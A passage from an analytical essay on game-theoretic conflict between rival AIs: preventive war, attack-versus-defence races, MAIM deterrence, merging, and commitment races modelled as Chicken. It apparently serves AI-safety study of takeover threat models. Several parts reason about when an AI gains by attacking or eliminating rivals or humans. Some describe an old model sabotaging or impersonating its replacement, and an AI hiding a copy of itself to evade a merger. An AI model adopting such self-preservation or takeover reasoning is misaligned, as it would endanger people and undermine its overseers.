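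Dependence can also end. Mohseni gives the example of the United States, which lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Once A can build its own factory, B's share depends on the damage B can do and any chance it has of winning.

A peaceful settlement can still be a disaster for the weaker side. Suppose B held 40 datacentres before A existed, and A could now take them all while losing the equivalent of 10. A would gain 30 by fighting, so B can keep at most 10 in a settlement. B therefore loses at least 30 even though no datacentre is destroyed. Mohseni stresses that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, which can be far less than it had before the two met. A has gained, and no other settlement would be better for both, so this is not a both-lose outcome.

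B would be safer if A shared some of its goals. In Mohseni's model, an AI can give some weight to people's welfare and the rest to a goal of its own. Suppose A divides its weight between B's goal and its own in the same way, B has no leverage, and the resources B needs would be worth nine times as much to A's own goal as to B's. A would leave B those resources only if it gave B's goal at least 90 percent of the weight. If the resources were worth the same to both goals, half would be enough. These numbers depend on how one chooses to measure each goal, but they show why a slight overlap in goals may not protect B from a rival whose own goal would gain much more from the same resources.

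If A wants only a limited amount, it may also have no reason to take what B holds. Mohseni accepts this, so the bleakest results depend on A having an open-ended goal, which more resources would always help it advance.

### When winning becomes nearly free

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that deals between human groups tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. They consider peace between two nuclear-armed countries stable because each knows that attacking could lead to its own destruction. That stability disappears if one country finds a reliable way to destroy the other. They expect people to be the weaker side in such an imbalance if companies build superintelligent agents before finding a way to make them safe.

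In this argument, mutual vulnerability protects the two nuclear powers, and it could also exist between unequal AIs if the weaker one had a secure means of retaliation. Even if A were certain to win, it would still have a reason to settle, because a deal would spare it what it would lose by fighting.

Bengio and colleagues also raise a motive that could outweigh this saving. An AI that wants to preserve itself may eliminate anyone who could threaten it later. Suppose A is certain to beat B but would lose 10 units of resources in the war, while guarding against B for as long as B survived would take 4. B can then keep at most 6 in a settlement. If guarding against B would take more than 10, A would prefer war to any settlement.

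B could reduce the effort A spends guarding against it by letting A inspect its computers or by running only on hardware that A controls. But this would also reduce the damage B could do, and the threat of that damage may have been A's only reason to spare it. B needs to remain dangerous enough to make an attack not worthwhile, without being so dangerous that leaving it alone is too risky for A.

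A also loses less in beating B as its advantage grows. Under Lanchester's square law, if B has 100 units of force and A has 200, A would lose about 27 units in a fight to the finish. With 1,000 units A would lose about 5, and with 10,000 about half a unit. If B's only leverage is the damage it can do in such a fight, its share of a settlement shrinks to almost nothing. Goldstein leaves this extreme out of his model and compares it to people stepping on ant-hills.

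In online debates about whether a misaligned AGI would settle with humanity, people disagree about how much a settlement would be worth. Optimists expect the AGI to negotiate because war is wasteful, and think even a tiny share of a vast future economy could leave people well off. Critics reply that people could demand no more than the AGI would lose by eliminating them. They also argue that an AGI hoping to expand into space would value Earth's resources most early on, when any delay would slow everything after it. That is also when people would most need land and food.

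A defeated AI might be easier to accommodate than defeated humans, since it doesn't need farmland. B could run slowly on a few computers or wait in storage while A expanded. A could also merge with B and give B's goals a small weight in a jointly built successor. If B mainly wants some modest project to continue, a small share may be enough. If B wants to fill the universe with something, it would lose nearly everything it hoped for, though it would still be better off than if A destroyed it.

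### A weak AI that can ruin the prize

The damage B can do does not necessarily shrink as A grows stronger. B may be unable to seize A's datacentres but still be able to wreck the power grid they depend on, or release a pathogen that kills the people who maintain them.

Suppose A and B hold 50 datacentres each, A has a 95 percent chance of winning a war, and the winner takes every datacentre that survives. If war did no damage, A could expect to end up with 95 datacentres on average, far more than the 50 it holds. If war would destroy 60 of the 100, A could expect only 38. A then has no reason to attack, and is "satisfied" in Powell's terms, even though its chance of winning is 45 points higher than its share of the datacentres.

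Threatening a ruinous war works better for keeping things than for gaining them. Suppose A holds 90 datacentres and B holds 10, and B threatens war unless it gets 20 more. War would be worth only as much to B as 2 datacentres, so B would lose most of what it has by carrying out the threat. A can therefore refuse and expect B to back down, unless B has bound itself to fight.

A must also believe that B can do the damage. Suppose each again holds 50 datacentres. A has a 95 percent chance of winning a war, but would lose the equivalent of 10 datacentres by fighting, even if B's threat were empty. A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B can destroy all 100 datacentres. War is then worth 0.95 × 70 − 10 = 56.5 datacentres to A, so A would rather attack than live with 50. B could prevent the attack by giving A seven datacentres. But if B thinks A puts the chance at 40 percent, B will expect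 A to value war at only 47 and will see no need to give up any. A will then attack, and if B's threat was real, both AIs will lose everything.

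## When one AI is overtaking the other

Two equally powerful AIs may not stay equal for long, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. An AI that expects to fall behind may do better to attack while it still has an even chance of winning than to wait and face a much stronger rival. Political scientists call such an attack a *preventive war*.

If B is overtaking A, both would still prefer some deal to a war, so unequal growth alone doesn't explain preventive war. B would willingly promise not to exploit its future strength. Fearon argues that war comes from a commitment problem, because A has no reason to believe that promise. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a rising state that wants to give such a guarantee and a declining state that wants to accept it, though both know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

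### A war that both sides would rather avoid

Suppose A and B dispute a prize that yields 1 in every period, such as the yearly output of a group of datacentres. Each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before (a *discount factor* of 0.9), so the prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize for good and each side loses c. A has a 50 percent chance of winning now, but only a 30 percent chance from next period on.

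If c is 1, war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each side. A steady half share of the prize would be worth 5 to each, so both would prefer that to war. But next period war will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to A. B can then cut A's share to 0.2 per period, and A will accept because it would get no more by fighting.

B cannot make up for this by giving A more now. Even if B gives A the whole prize this period, which is worth 1, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to A, less than the 4 it expects from war. A therefore attacks, although a steady even split would have left both sides better off.

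If war costs each side some other amount c, the best peace B can offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × (3 − c) to A, or 1 if c is more than 3. A attacks unless c is at least 4, when war would cost the two sides a combined 8 out of a prize worth 10. If A's chance of winning stayed at 50 percent, B could offer a peace worth 1 + 0.9 × (5 − c), which is always worth more to A than war.

| A's chance of winning now | A's chance from next period on | Loss to each side that would stop A from attacking |
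|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Any |
| 80% | 80% | Any |
| 50% | 45% | Any |
| 30% | 10% | 2 or more |
| 50% | 30% | 4 or more |
| 80% | 60% | 7 or more |

Two AIs can keep the peace whether they are equal or very unequal in power, as long as their relative power will not change. If one AI's chance of winning a war is about to drop by 20 percentage points, equal power today protects neither of them unless war would be ruinous. A declining AI is harder to deter when it is still much stronger than its rival than when the two are equal, because it has more to gain by fighting now.

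The prospect of mutual destruction may not be enough to stop A from attacking. Suppose the only downside of war is a chance that it destroys both AIs. If that chance is 50 percent, war now is worth 2.5 to A, while the best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35. A would attack unless it put the chance of mutual destruction above about 57 percent.

These figures assume that B can hold A to the bare minimum next period. If A could instead secure a share that matched its chance of winning, worth 3, it would attack only if c were below 1.3. If A could also demand an extra amount equal to everything B would lose by fighting, it would attack only if c were below about 0.7. The amount of damage needed to deter A therefore depends heavily on how well A expects to bargain later, though in all three cases A would attack if war did little enough damage.

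When the prospect of ruin prevents a war, the declining AI, A, may still do badly. If c is 4, A gets at most the whole prize for one period and then nothing, because by the next period it would rather give up everything than fight. B gains what A loses, so they do not both lose.

### How fast and how certain the decline must be

Powell (2006) finds that only a large and rapid shift in power leads to this kind of war. If c is 1 in the example, A attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 7 points in one period. If that chance instead falls from 50 to 30 percent in four steps of 5 points, B can give A enough at each step to make waiting worthwhile.

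More frequent deals would not help much. If A and B renegotiated every month instead of every year, A's chance of winning would fall less between deals, but B would also have less to offer each time.

Patience makes the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, the whole prize is worth 100 and one period's output is worth 1. If war would cost each side 10, still a tenth of the prize, A attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 0.6 points in one period. An AI with plans for the distant future might therefore fight over a change for which a less patient one would accept compensation.

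A may attack even if it isn't sure that it will fall behind. In the original example with c at 1, suppose A's chance of winning will either fall to 30 percent or stay at 50 percent. A attacks if it thinks the chance of a fall is more than 1 in 3. Some preventive wars would therefore aim to stop an overtaking that would not have happened anyway.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would fight such a war over superintelligent AI. Policymakers have no experience of it and may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. These reasons apply less when AIs themselves decide whether to fight. An advanced AI is unlikely to dismiss the technology as science fiction, and it may be better than a government at estimating how fast its rival is improving.

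Uncertainty about which AI will pull ahead is less dangerous than knowing. Suppose A and B are equal now, and next period A's chance of winning will be either 30 or 70 percent, with equal probability. If A waits, its chance of winning is still 50 percent on average, so B can easily offer A enough to keep the peace. The danger returns if they learn which of them will pull ahead while the other can still win.

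The rising AI, by contrast, should want to delay any war. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states won't go to war, but that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they did so in the Second World War. A rising AI might also go to war if it expects its rival to attack it, or to cut off its supply of chips, before it has finished growing.

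A first-strike advantage creates the same problem even if neither AI is growing. For example, A's chance of winning could fall by 40 percentage points, from 70 percent if it strikes now to 30 percent if it waits and B strikes. Powell argues that the same mechanism causes preventive wars, first-strike attacks and disputes over things that add to a side's strength. In each case, a side gives up bargaining power by keeping the peace, and its rival cannot promise not to use that power. Powell describes the result as a temporarily strong side using its power to lock in a better payoff.

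### A race between attack and defence

In these examples, A can attack as soon as it wants to. A real attack would take time to prepare, and this could decide the outcome if one AI is only weeks ahead of the other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AGIs, a leader and a laggard that comes into existence later. The delay between them is the *lag time*. The leader needs a certain *attack time* to plan and carry out an attack, and the laggard needs a certain *defence time* to protect itself. An attack permanently disables the laggard unless it has finished its defence, so the leader wins outright if

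attack time < lag time + defence time

Each AGI also needs time after it is created before it can attack or defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume this delay is the same for both, so it doesn't affect who wins.

They give two numerical cases in which the lag, the attack time and the defence time each vary randomly around an average. If the unit is days, the lag in the first case averages 60 days, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, and the leader is almost certain to win. In the second case, the lag averages 15 days, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3. The laggard is then usually safe after 18 days, and the leader wins about 0.3 percent of the time.

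Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to get a rough answer without exact times. The leader always wins if either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and an even shorter defence time might think there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of these conditions holds. The leader's chance of winning is then at least 92 percent, because the leader may also win in some of the remaining cases. The figure is only an illustration, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not measure any of the times.

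Equal power offers little protection if attacks are faster than defences. If an attack takes 5 days and a defence takes 7, an AI that is just an hour ahead of the other wins. Before either AI knows which is ahead, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, so they are at power parity, but the war still has a clear winner and loser.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AI choose whether to attack. If the leader values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 40, it attacks when it thinks its chance of success is above about 17 percent. If a failed attack is worth 0, the threshold rises to 50 percent. But a leader that is 92 percent sure of winning would attack unless failure were worth less than about −525, a loss more than five times as large as the value of victory. They conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless the penalty for failure is substantial. The laggard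 will nearly always defend, because otherwise an attack would destroy it.

An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to attack, since its attack is less likely to work, and more reason to defend. Evenly matched AIs are the most likely to be unsure, so this gives them some protection. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that this result seems to contradict the usual view that uncertainty causes wars. That view concerns two sides that might reach a deal if they knew more, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model assumes that the AGIs don't bargain.

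They defend this assumption by arguing that the leader couldn't commit to a deal, because it would still gain by attacking after the laggard made a concession. They add that if capability grows at least steadily, the leader's chance of winning will stay the same or rise, so concessions would only make a later attack more tempting.

The claim about the leader's chance of winning depends on how force turns into victory. Suppose the leader has 20 units of force to the laggard's 10, and each gains 90 more. If the leader's chance depends on the difference in force, it stays the same. But if it depends on the ratio, and m, which measures how decisive an advantage in force is, equals 1, it falls from 67 to 52 percent. The leader is then the declining side and has a reason to attack early to avoid losing its lead.

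The model also assumes that the two AIs need the same time to attack or defend, that chance plays no part in whether an attack works, that neither can see what the other has chosen, and that they meet only once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss how to relax each of these. For the risk of mutual destruction, the most important assumption is that a successful attack leaves the victim unable to do anything, which is why the model predicts a one-sided win. If the victim had weapons that could survive and retaliate, an attack that succeeded in every other way could still ruin both sides.

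### An AI whose replacement is on the way

The rival that overtakes an AI could be its own next version. Developers often replace their models, and a replacement may have slightly different goals. Some people who write about AI risk online argue that an AI with long-term plans would see its replacement as a deadly rival. In their example, an AI wants to fill the universe with blue paperclips, and its developers are about to release a version that prefers red ones. The new version will have fewer bugs, more training data and first use of any new research, so the old version's chances of getting its way only get worse with time. The old version could sabotage the new one, pose as it, or start a war.

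The same reasoning applies to an AI that expects many new rivals. If it waits, it has more time to prepare a takeover, but it will also have to beat more AIs afterwards. Suppose its chance of taking over from people is 1 percent now and grows by half each year, while the number of equally strong AIs doubles. Next year it would have a 1.5 percent chance of taking over and an even chance of then beating the other AI, for an overall chance of 0.75 percent, so it does better to attack now. If its chance of taking over doubled each year and the number of AIs grew only by half, it would do better to wait. An AI that improves slowly may therefore be more likely to attack than one that improves quickly, even though its attack will probably fail.

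This argument assumes that the AIs want everything and can't make deals. If the old version could trust somebody to deliver a universe with 5 percent blue paperclips, it would prefer that to a 1 percent chance of a completely blue one. The argument is also a better reason to expect desperate attacks than mutual destruction, because an AI with almost no chance of winning usually can't do its rival much harm, unless it has a weapon far more destructive than you'd expect from its other capabilities, such as a pathogen or a way to shut down the power grid.

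### Slowing the change or paying for it

If a fast change in power would cause a war, the AIs could agree to slow the change. In the example with c at 1, B could limit its growth so that A's chance of winning never fell below 44 percent. B could then satisfy A with a deal worth slightly more than 4 and keep nearly 6 for itself, instead of the 4 it would get from war. B therefore has good reason to limit its growth if A would otherwise attack.

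B's agreement to limit its growth is also a promise, but A may be able to enforce it. If A sees B exceed the limit while A's chance of winning is still about 44 percent, A can carry out its threat to attack, so B has little to gain by cheating. The limit would not protect A if B could grow in secret, or jump to a 70 percent chance of winning before A noticed. Chips and power stations are easier to count than software improvements, but an agreement that covered only hardware might not stop B from overtaking A through better software.

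B could also compensate A for its decline. In the example, the best peace B can offer is worth 2.8 to A and war is worth 4, so B would have to find another 1.2 that A could use at once or that B could never take back. B might do better to give A something that keeps it strong, such as datacentres or weapons. Such a concession is dangerous when the AI receiving it is already pulling ahead, but A is falling behind, so the concession reduces the change in power that was about to cause a war.

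Another possibility is to make B's promise more believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not crush them if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. It finds this hard if the adversaries are very confident that the United States would gain this advantage and use it against them. It considers uncertainty more realistic, and in that case partly reassuring them may be enough to prevent an attack. Likewise, in the example, A will keep the peace if it thinks there is at least a 45 percent chance that B will stick to an even split after this period.

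Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could instruct its AIs not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build an AI without this rule. But he doubts that it would accept such a strict limit, and thinks that a state can do little before it gains a decisive advantage that would still bind it afterwards. An AI might be able to build a similar rule into itself, but its rival would still have to check that every copy had the rule.

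A could also slow B down by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply the logic of preventive war to states that are building AI. They propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate the others with AI can expect them to sabotage its projects, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on datacentres. Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat may not deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by stopping a project as by having a rival wreck it. David Abecassis argues that self-improving AIs could pull ahead within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections allow months or years, that having to protect its projects from sabotage would slow even a determined state, and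 that the race would create a risk of war with or without MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together these give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working as its proponents expect.

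### Merging into one AI

Two AIs might also solve the commitment problem by merging, so that neither is left to overtake the other. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep a larger company's managers and staff working in their interest. Two AIs could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, and give it everything they own. They would need to check the new AI only while they were building it, which Dai thinks would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

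In the example with c at 1, a successor that always spent half the prize on each AI's goal would be worth 5 to each AI, compared with 4 from war. It wouldn't matter that B was about to become stronger, because B would no longer exist as a separate AI with its own forces.

A weighted average of the two AIs' goals is not always a good way to divide the prize, however. If each AI's utility is the share of the prize that goes to its goal, a successor that gives A's goal a weight of 49 percent and B's 51 percent will spend everything on B's goal. Such AIs would have to agree directly on how to divide the prize, or draw lots. Weights work better if each AI values additional resources less as it gets more of them.

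Merging also takes time. If A's chance of winning will fall to 30 percent before the successor is ready, B can then stop working on it and demand better terms. A would foresee this, so a merger prevents a preventive war only if the AIs can finish it before the balance of power changes much, or if A keeps enough control over the unfinished successor to stop B from taking it over.

Verification may be harder when only two AIs are left. Dai considers minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal. They might need a trusted third party to check that everyone has done this, and he asks who would play that role when only two groups remained. Two AIs that build a successor have a related problem. Each can inspect the successor, but it also has to know that the other has handed over everything. An AI can copy itself to computers anywhere in the world, so B could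 keep a hidden copy with its old goals and let it rebuild after the merger.

Critics of the idea have also questioned whether advanced AIs will have goals that can be averaged. An AI's goals may exist only as patterns spread through a neural network, with no explicit utility function to copy into a successor. A similar objection to the merger in *AI 2027* is that extracting an AI's values might take impractically long. Defenders reply that the AIs could merge without an explicit utility function, by isolating the parts of each network that represent its goals and building a successor that maximised a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They expect AIs that can't do this to lose out to those that can, because AIs that can merge will cooperate better.

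Over a long period with many AIs, competition could plausibly favor those that are better at merging, but this gives little reassurance about the first two powerful AIs. Their developers may not have designed either of them to merge, and a preventive war could begin before competition had this effect. AIs with simple goals might find merging easiest, which is little comfort to people because human values are complicated.

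### Who benefits as a merged system learns

Two AIs that expect different futures may not want a successor that gives each AI's goals a fixed weight. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study a system that acts for two owners with different goals and different beliefs. They look for *Pareto-optimal* policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. The economist John Harsanyi had already proved that if the owners have the same beliefs, such a system should give each owner's utility a fixed weight. Critch and Russell prove that if the owners' beliefs differ, the weights should change as the system learns which owner made better predictions.

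In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, although neither cares about the colour. No robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected value of 27.

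The general rule is to multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner gave to what the system has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. If the system then observes something else that Alice had thought 90 percent likely and Bob 10 percent likely, the ratio becomes 81 to 1.

Two AIs that each expect to overtake the other could still agree to merge if their successor will give the whole prize to the goal of whichever AI was right. Suppose A and B are each 90 percent sure that their own research will turn out to be better. Each may refuse to merge on equal terms because it expects to be able to demand more later. But if the prize is worth 10, each values the merger with this condition at 9, so they can agree to it even though they disagree about who would have won the race.

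Critch and Russell hope that shared systems of this kind could give nations an alternative to an arms race. Their result assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, an AI that learned how confident its rival was might revise its own estimate, making the bet less attractive.

The bigger difficulty is that such contracts, as Critch and Russell note, could help negotiations only if the owners remained willing to uphold them after the bets had been settled. If A's prediction is wrong, A's goal gets almost nothing, and A would rather fight than accept that if it still has the forces to do so. A successor that settles bets between its owners can therefore prevent a war only if the losing AI has already given up the means to start one.

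## When each AI commits itself to demands the other will not meet

Suppose A and B know each other's strength exactly, neither is overtaking the other, and both can make commitments they cannot break. They could still ruin each other, because each may have to choose its commitments before it knows what the other has chosen. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) describes a simple case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource, but each needs time to check what the other has done. Both lock in the demand during the delay, so neither successor can back down.

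Two AIs make *incompatible commitments* when each binds itself to demands before it knows the other's, and the demands cannot all be met. Clifton points out that better proof and firmer promises don't solve the problem, since an AI will sometimes have to commit while unsure what others have committed to. Firmer promises may even make it worse. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it helps AIs keep treaties but also extort each other.

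### Why an AI might tie its own hands

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet that he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale. Schelling also saw that if both sides commit themselves in this way, they may be unable to reach a deal.

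A threat of mutual ruin is hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt the threatener too. Schelling's answer was *brinkmanship*, in which a side deliberately creates a risk of war that it doesn't fully control. Suppose A and B each have 50, A demands 80, leaving B with 20, and war is worth −100 to each. War can be worth less than nothing because it may destroy things the AIs already had. If resisting would bring a 21 percent chance of war, B expects 18.5 from resisting and 20 from giving in, so it gives in. If B resists anyway, A loses 31.5 on average, compared with 150 if war were certain, so the smaller threat is easier to believe. But B can do the same to A, and if both create a separate 21 percent risk and neither yields, the chance of war is about 38 percent.

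Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AIs that judge each option only by its expected consequences could end up racing to commit first. Such an AI will threaten a rival that it expects to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat, however unfair. Whichever commits first can therefore get most of what is at stake. An AI counts as second if it has already learned of its rival's commitment when it chooses its own, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time.

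All the agents would do better if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early, so even a clever AI may commit before it understands the situation well. People face the same temptation, but Kokotajlo notes that an AI could make a lifelong commitment just by altering its code, and may have less reason to worry about its reputation. He thinks the stakes are high enough that the problem deserves far more thought, though he doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

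### A game of Chicken between two AIs

The usual model of this problem is Chicken, the contest between two drivers in which the one who swerves loses. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100, and each must commit to a soft demand or a hard one without seeing the other's choice.

| | B is soft | B is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **A is soft** | 50 each | 20 for A, 80 for B |
| **A is hard** | 80 for A, 20 for B | War, worth w to each |

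If w is below 20, each AI does better being hard when the other is soft and soft when the other is hard. The game has two equilibria in which one AI is hard and the other soft, so no war happens in either. But the AIs are in identical positions, so they can't tell from the game which of them should give way.

In the third equilibrium, each AI chooses at random. If B is hard with probability p, A expects 20p + 50(1 − p) from being soft and wp + 80(1 − p) from being hard. A is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which gives

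p = 30 / (50 − w)

The same is true for B, so both are hard, and they fight, with probability p².

| Value of war to each AI (w) | Chance that each is hard | Chance of war | What each AI expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| −100 | 20% | 4% | 44 |
| −1,000 | 2.9% | 0.08% | 49.1 |

The more destructive a war would be, the less likely the AIs are to clash, though a clash always remains possible. The threat of greater destruction also leaves both AIs better off on average, because the extra caution outweighs the extra damage.

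These figures assume that there are only two possible demands, that both AIs know all the payoffs, that they choose independently, and that each correctly judges how likely the other is to be hard. The last assumption matters a great deal. If war is worth −100, an AI does better to be hard whenever it thinks its rival's chance of being hard is below 20 percent. If both AIs put that chance at 10 percent, both will be hard and war is certain. If war is worth −1,000, an AI does better to be hard only if it puts that chance below 3 percent.

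*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) attributes the uncooperative choice in Chicken to greed rather than fear. In the earlier example of a surprise attack, A could prevent war by convincing B that A was peaceful. In Chicken, B is more tempted to be hard the more certain it is that A will be soft.

Two AIs trained by similar methods might not choose independently. If they are sure to make the same choice, the only possible results are 50 each or war, so an AI that takes this into account will be soft. Being soft can also be the better choice when a match is uncertain. Suppose A thinks B will match its choice with probability s, whichever choice A makes. Being soft is then worth 20 + 30s to A, and being hard is worth 80 − (80 − w)s, where w is the value of war. If war is worth 0, A should be soft when s is above about 55 percent, and if war is worth −100, when s is above about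 29 percent.

This helps only if each AI treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. If each instead takes the other's choice as fixed, thinking alike could be dangerous, because each might conclude that its rival will probably be soft.

A coin toss that both can see would also work. If they agree beforehand that heads means A is hard and B is soft, and tails means the reverse, each expects 50 and they never fight. Neither gains by ignoring the coin if it expects the other to follow the result, so in this game the agreement doesn't have to be binding. But the AIs have to communicate before they commit, and each has to accept an average of 50.

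### Whether equal power makes a clash less likely

One clear advantage of equal power is that an even split is an obvious answer for the two AIs. Schelling called such answers *focal points*. Goldstein gives the example of people who win a prize if they all silently name the same positive number. They tend to choose 1, because each expects the others to find it obvious.

But A and B may disagree about what counts as "even". Suppose they are equally likely to win a war for 100 datacentres, of which A already holds 70. B may think equal power calls for 50 each, while A may think it fair for each to keep what it has. If A commits to keeping 70 and B commits to getting 50, their demands add up to 120 datacentres, so they cannot both be met.

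The same can happen to AIs that hold nothing yet and have studied bargaining theory. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Suppose both AIs get nothing without a deal, A values all 100 units of a prize equally, and B has a use for only 50 of them. The Nash solution gives each AI 50 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution,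 their demands add up to about 117 units, more than the 100 available. Each sees the other as a bully, even though both are defending standards that economists have proposed.

An even split is not an obvious compromise for unequal AIs, though they might instead divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning. However, they may be less likely to commit without knowing what the other has done. If A is years ahead, B will probably know A's demands before B can commit to anything. Equal AIs that appear at about the same time are more likely to commit before either knows what the other has done.

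Focal points matter again if a war begins, because both sides may want to limit it. Goldstein gives an example in which limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and total war 0.1. If only one side escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side does better to hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Schelling thought that such restraint depends on lines both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. Restraint is also helped if each side can respond to a breach in kind.

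Goldstein fears that AIs and people would share few such lines, since AIs may have no civilians or cities for people to spare in return. Two AIs have more in common. Each could, for example, leave the other's power stations alone and retaliate against a matching target if the other broke the rule. This depends more on their owning similar things than on their having equal power. Two equally strong AIs might have no matching targets if one ran in a few large datacentres and the other on millions of hijacked computers.

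### What committing first does for a weaker AI

Suppose again that A has an 80 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and that each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Both would then rather accept any split that gives A between 70 and 90 than go to war. Whichever AI commits first can demand nearly everything in that range, so committing first is worth up to 20 to either. At even odds, the range runs from 40 to 60, so committing first is still worth up to 20.

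The advantage of committing first therefore depends on how much damage war would do. If war would leave both AIs with nothing, whichever commits first can demand nearly the whole prize, even if it is much weaker. Mutual vulnerability makes AIs more cautious about a clash, as the Chicken example shows, but it also gives each more reason to race to commit first.

A commitment can turn an empty threat into a real one. In the earlier example of the ruinous war, A held 90 datacentres and could safely refuse B's demand for 20 more. If B binds itself, before A decides, to fight if A refuses, A does better to hand them over, because it would keep 70 datacentres, while war is worth only 38 to it. But A has reason to foresee this and bind itself never to give in. If each commits without knowing that the other has, they fight a war that neither wanted.

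A weak AI that commits hastily would beat a strong one that studies the situation first, if the strong one gives in to whatever commitments it discovers. Some people who discuss the problem find it suspicious that an AI could win by thinking less, and they take this as a sign that capable AIs would not give in so readily.

### Refusing to reward early commitments

An AI could make early commitments unprofitable by sometimes refusing unfair demands. Clifton lists Yudkowsky's version of this idea among the promising approaches to bargaining between agents with different standards of fairness. Suppose A demands 67 and B thinks A should get only 50. If refusal leaves both with nothing, B can accept just under 75 percent of the time. A then gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it would have done better to ask for 50. If refusal means a war worth −100 to each, B can accept just under 90 percent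 of the time and still make the higher demand unprofitable.

B is no longer certain to go to war over a small disagreement, and a rival that knows B's policy has no reason to be greedy. But A may have fixed its demand before it knew how B would respond, or may sincerely think that 67 is fair. In either case, they fight slightly more than 1 time in 10. Critics add that A could adopt a similar policy and punish B for insisting that 50 is fair. Each policy is designed to influence a rival that will adapt to it, so neither works on a rival that has already committed.

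Others suggest that an AI should refuse to look at the other's commitments. In the game of Chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded. If both are blindfolded, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel, but they can still crash because each must choose whether to swerve without seeing what the other does.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first argued, similarly, that a superintelligence could resist its rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still claimed that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster, which is useful but much weaker than the title's claim.

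### Programs that read each other's code

If two AIs act through programs that can read each other, they may be able to avoid committing themselves without knowing the other's commitments. Matching programs, like those that make conditional disclosure possible, can also secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows why this is not enough when the two sides want different deals. In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their owners. The first owner values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, while the second values slot 1 at 1 and slot 2 at 3. Both value slot 3 at 1 and a failure to agree at 0.

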